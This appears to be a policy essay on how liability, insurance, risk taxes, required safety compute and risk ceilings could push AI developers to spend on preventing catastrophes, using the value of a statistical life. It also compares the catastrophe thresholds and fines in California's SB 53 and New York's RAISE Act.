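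Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that hides its latest model can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also offers some evidence that fear of falling behind contributed to participants' unsafe choices, even when they had no particular taste for risk. In the experiment, pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half.

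In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, committing to internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not mention speed. Gan estimates that if every company in a race between developers raised safety's share of its computing from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the companies would also develop faster. Under a spending threshold, a developer could likewise buy every safety measure that passes the test and then lose part of the benefit by speeding up, unless the rule also counts delay as a safety measure.

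### Who estimates the risk

A developer that applies the threshold to itself must also estimate how dangerous its own project is. Suppose a $1 billion measure would halve the chance of an accident that kills a million people. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the measure would prevent an expected 500 deaths at $2 million each, and the developer must buy it. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it would prevent an expected 50 deaths at $20 million each, and the developer may refuse. The developer saves $1 billion by using the lower estimate, and no accident record exists to show which estimate is right.

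Outsiders cannot easily replace the developer's estimate, because the developer knows its own systems best. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that relying on lawsuits alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse, because society depends so much on developers to discover and understand their systems' risks. A company that investigates a danger may produce evidence that is later used against it in court, as GM seems to have feared when it told employees which words to avoid. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work before an accident happens.

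### Liability beyond a company's worth

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, but only up to what the company owns. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion runs a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, equivalent to about 700,000 deaths at the VSL. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the firm expects to pay only 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion.

| Safety measure | Reduction in expected harm | Reduction in what the firm expects to pay |
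|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of the accident | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Cuts the harm from $10 trillion to $2 trillion | $80 billion | Nothing |

The second measure would save more than half a million lives if the accident happened, but the firm would go bankrupt either way. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about an AI system that kills a million people.

In practice the firm would expect to pay even less, because American courts usually value a death well below the VSL. Victims may also have to prove that the developer was negligent, which is difficult when nobody fully understands how a system works. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model law, would make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove negligence. That would help victims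 when the company can afford the damages, but it would not change either row of the table, which already assumes the firm always loses in court.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way around this limit. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would have courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse. The firm in the example leaves $90 billion of expected harm unpaid. If the flaw that might cause the catastrophe also has a 30% chance of causing a minor accident, the damages for the minor accident would need to be

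$90 billion / 0.3 = $300 billion

so that the firm expects to pay the missing $90 billion. Viscusi's penalty formula divides by the chance of being caught in the same way. The firm could just about survive such an award. But if the chance of a minor accident were 5%, the damages would have to be $1.8 trillion, more than the firm is worth. The method therefore works here only if the chance of a minor accident is at least 9%, and a catastrophe that comes without warning escapes it completely.

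*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also objects that an award based on harm that never happened would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. It adds that accidents that reliably indicate a larger danger may be hard to find, and that a jury's guess about a hypothetical catastrophe is an unreliable guide to what companies should fix. Weil concedes, in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that a company might learn to prevent the minor accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore base the damages on how closely the two are linked, which a jury would also have to estimate.

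### Insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems. If the firm in the example had to carry $3 trillion in coverage, a fair premium would be 1% of that, or $30 billion, three times what the firm expects to pay without insurance. Because the insurer's own money would be at stake, it would have a reason to check the developer's risk estimate and to charge less for a safer design.

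An insurance requirement has little effect if the developer isn't liable, because an insurer pays only what its customer owes. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made this objection to a California proposal that treated insurance as a substitute for liability. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability can hurt the people it protects if it raises the cost of insuring them by more than the added safety is worth. This objection applies more strongly to customers, who pay for the coverage through prices, than to bystanders, who buy nothing from the developer.

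No private insurer could pay for a $10 trillion disaster. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* therefore proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort, as it already does in part for nuclear power and terrorism, and charge each developer according to its risk. The firm would pay the government $90 billion for the harm it could not cover itself, or $45 billion if it halved the chance of an accident. Because the firm would pay before any disaster, the premium would give it a reason to reduce the risk even if the government could never fully compensate the victims.

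### Taxing the risk

A tax could do the same without an insurance contract. Each year the developer would pay

chance of an accident × deaths if it happens × VSL

A project with a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of killing a million people causes 100 expected deaths a year. At a tax of $14.2 million per expected death, its developer would owe $1.42 billion a year. A safety measure that halved the chance would prevent 50 expected deaths and save $710 million in tax each year, so the developer would buy it at any annual cost below that. The developer would therefore spend up to $14.2 million per expected death prevented. The regulator would not need to know what safety measures cost or which ones exist.

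It does need to know the chance of an accident. If its estimate is ten times too low, the tax will be too, and the developer will stop spending on safety once saving another life costs more than $1.42 million. Collecting the money only after an accident would avoid the need for an estimate but bring back the problem of bankruptcy. A developer that wrongly believed its system was safe would also barely increase its safety spending.

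The tax on AI chips that Jones suggests would not require officials to measure risk, because they could count chips instead. Anthropic's computing costs close to $40 billion a year, so a 10% tax on it would raise about $4 billion, more than twice the grants expected for AI safety in 2026. But a developer that made its system safer would still owe the same tax. The tax could therefore pay for safety research and discourage large projects, but it could not make a developer apply the threshold.

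Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, argue against taxing AI to protect workers. They study a single company that sells AI able to replace human labor and gives some weight to society's welfare as well as its own profit. Its best price P satisfies

(P − MC) / P = M / ε

where MC is the cost of supplying one more unit, ε measures how strongly customers respond to price, and M reflects the company's motives. M is 1 for a company that cares only about profit and 0 for one that cares only about efficiency. If MC is $10 and ε is 2, the first company charges $20 and the second $10. Lehr and Restrepo applied the model to AI that could do 525 different jobs at half the cost of a worker. They concluded that a company that values welfare should usually charge less than the profit-maximizing price, because the gains from cheaper AI far exceeded its effects on inequality. A tax would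 raise prices that market power had already pushed too high.

Their model assumes AI that carries no existential risk, and even a small risk of death can reverse the result. If each unit sold caused a one-in-a-million chance of someone's death, the VSL would add $14.20 to its true cost, making $24.20. The company that cared only about efficiency should then charge more than the one that cared only about profit. (Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.)

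### Requiring safety work directly

A regulator could tell a developer how much computing to devote to safety instead of taxing risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether that computing should come from customers or from capability research. The regulator in the model minimizes the chance of catastrophe while limiting the services that customers lose and allowing at most 12 months' delay. In the model, taking computing from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a lower-risk case. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months of development.

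Taking computing from capability research gives safety work more time, but customers then wait longer for the finished system and for the computing that becomes free when it is finished. In the main case, taking computing from customers costs less if they could use more than 63.5% of all computing once development ends. If they could use less than that, some of the computing should come from capability research.

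The model has one company, a regulator that can see and enforce how computing is used, and a danger that ends when development stops. Its results list lost services and risk separately, with neither in dollars, but the VSL can be used to put a dollar value on the risk. Even if the catastrophe killed only 1 American in 1,000, cutting its chance by 24 percentage points would prevent about 82,000 expected deaths, worth $1.2 trillion. That is probably far more than the lost services are worth, so the decision depends on whether safety research works as well as Gan assumes.

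### Limits on risk

The Federal Aviation Administration's 2020 licensing rules set a ceiling on the risk that a private rocket launch may pose to the general public. A launch may cause no more than 0.0001 expected casualties, counting both deaths and serious injuries, and the risk to any one person may not exceed 1 in a million.

A risk ceiling takes no account of cost, so it can require too much spending or too little. Suppose a launch would cause 0.0002 expected casualties, and cutting that to the limit of 0.0001 would cost $1 million. The company must spend the money or not launch, even though the fix costs $10 billion per casualty prevented. Once at the limit, it can refuse a $100 measure that would halve the remaining risk at $2 million per casualty prevented. At the VSL, eliminating all the risk that the ceiling permits is worth at most $1,420 per launch.

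The same ceiling would allow a project that could kill every American at most a 1 in 3.4 trillion chance of doing so. Rocket companies can draw on a long record of launches and failures, but no test of an AI system could demonstrate a risk that low. A ceiling for AI would have to be much higher. Regulators could then use the VSL to decide how much a developer must spend to reduce risks that fall under the ceiling, as British regulators use the value of preventing a fatality under the ALARP rule.

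The AI Futures Project has suggested capping existential risk at 1% per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors. Even that cap would allow a 26% chance of catastrophe over 30 months. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, tests whether a regulator could promise both a monthly ceiling and a limit on delay, since a long delay might let a foreign rival take the lead. The model's ceiling is 4.9% a month, and development may take 30 months instead of 18.

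Without safety research, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as this ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. Gan assumes that a company using all its computing for safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total. Since only 30 months are available, no plan can succeed unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed (17.2 / 30). Gan found a plan that works if it is 69% as productive. The company does only safety research for a year, then develops at its original pace while still using its spare computing for safety. This plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of five years' services.

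The ceiling by itself promises much less, because a company that stayed exactly at 4.9% for 30 months would face a total risk of

1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30) = 77%

A limit on the total would be clearer than a test based on the VSL. Both require knowing how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

### What AI laws use now

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Both define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures a set number of people or causes a set amount of property damage. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) contains the text of the California law. A California Assembly analysis lists the numbers in an earlier draft, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)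 lists those in the New York law before its amendment.

| Version | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Damage divided by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53, as passed | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| RAISE Act, before amendment | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $20 million |

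The figures in the last column are close to the VSL only by coincidence. Both legislatures halved the number of people and left the dollar amount unchanged, which would have doubled the dollar value of a life if they had meant to set one. The definitions determine which dangers a developer must plan for, but they don't specify how much it must spend to prevent them.

Companies' own policies take a similar approach. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. No leading developer appears to have published a value per life for deciding which safety measures to buy.

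The penalties are also unrelated to the VSL. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's limit is $1 million per violation. These fines are for violating the laws' requirements, not for causing deaths, but a developer deciding whether to comply would compare them with the cost of complying. By comparison, preventing 50 deaths is worth $710 million at the VSL.

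The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could check a developer's own risk estimate. But unless the bill also required insurance or payment in advance, the $1 trillion firm would still expect to pay only $10 billion for $100 billion of expected harm.
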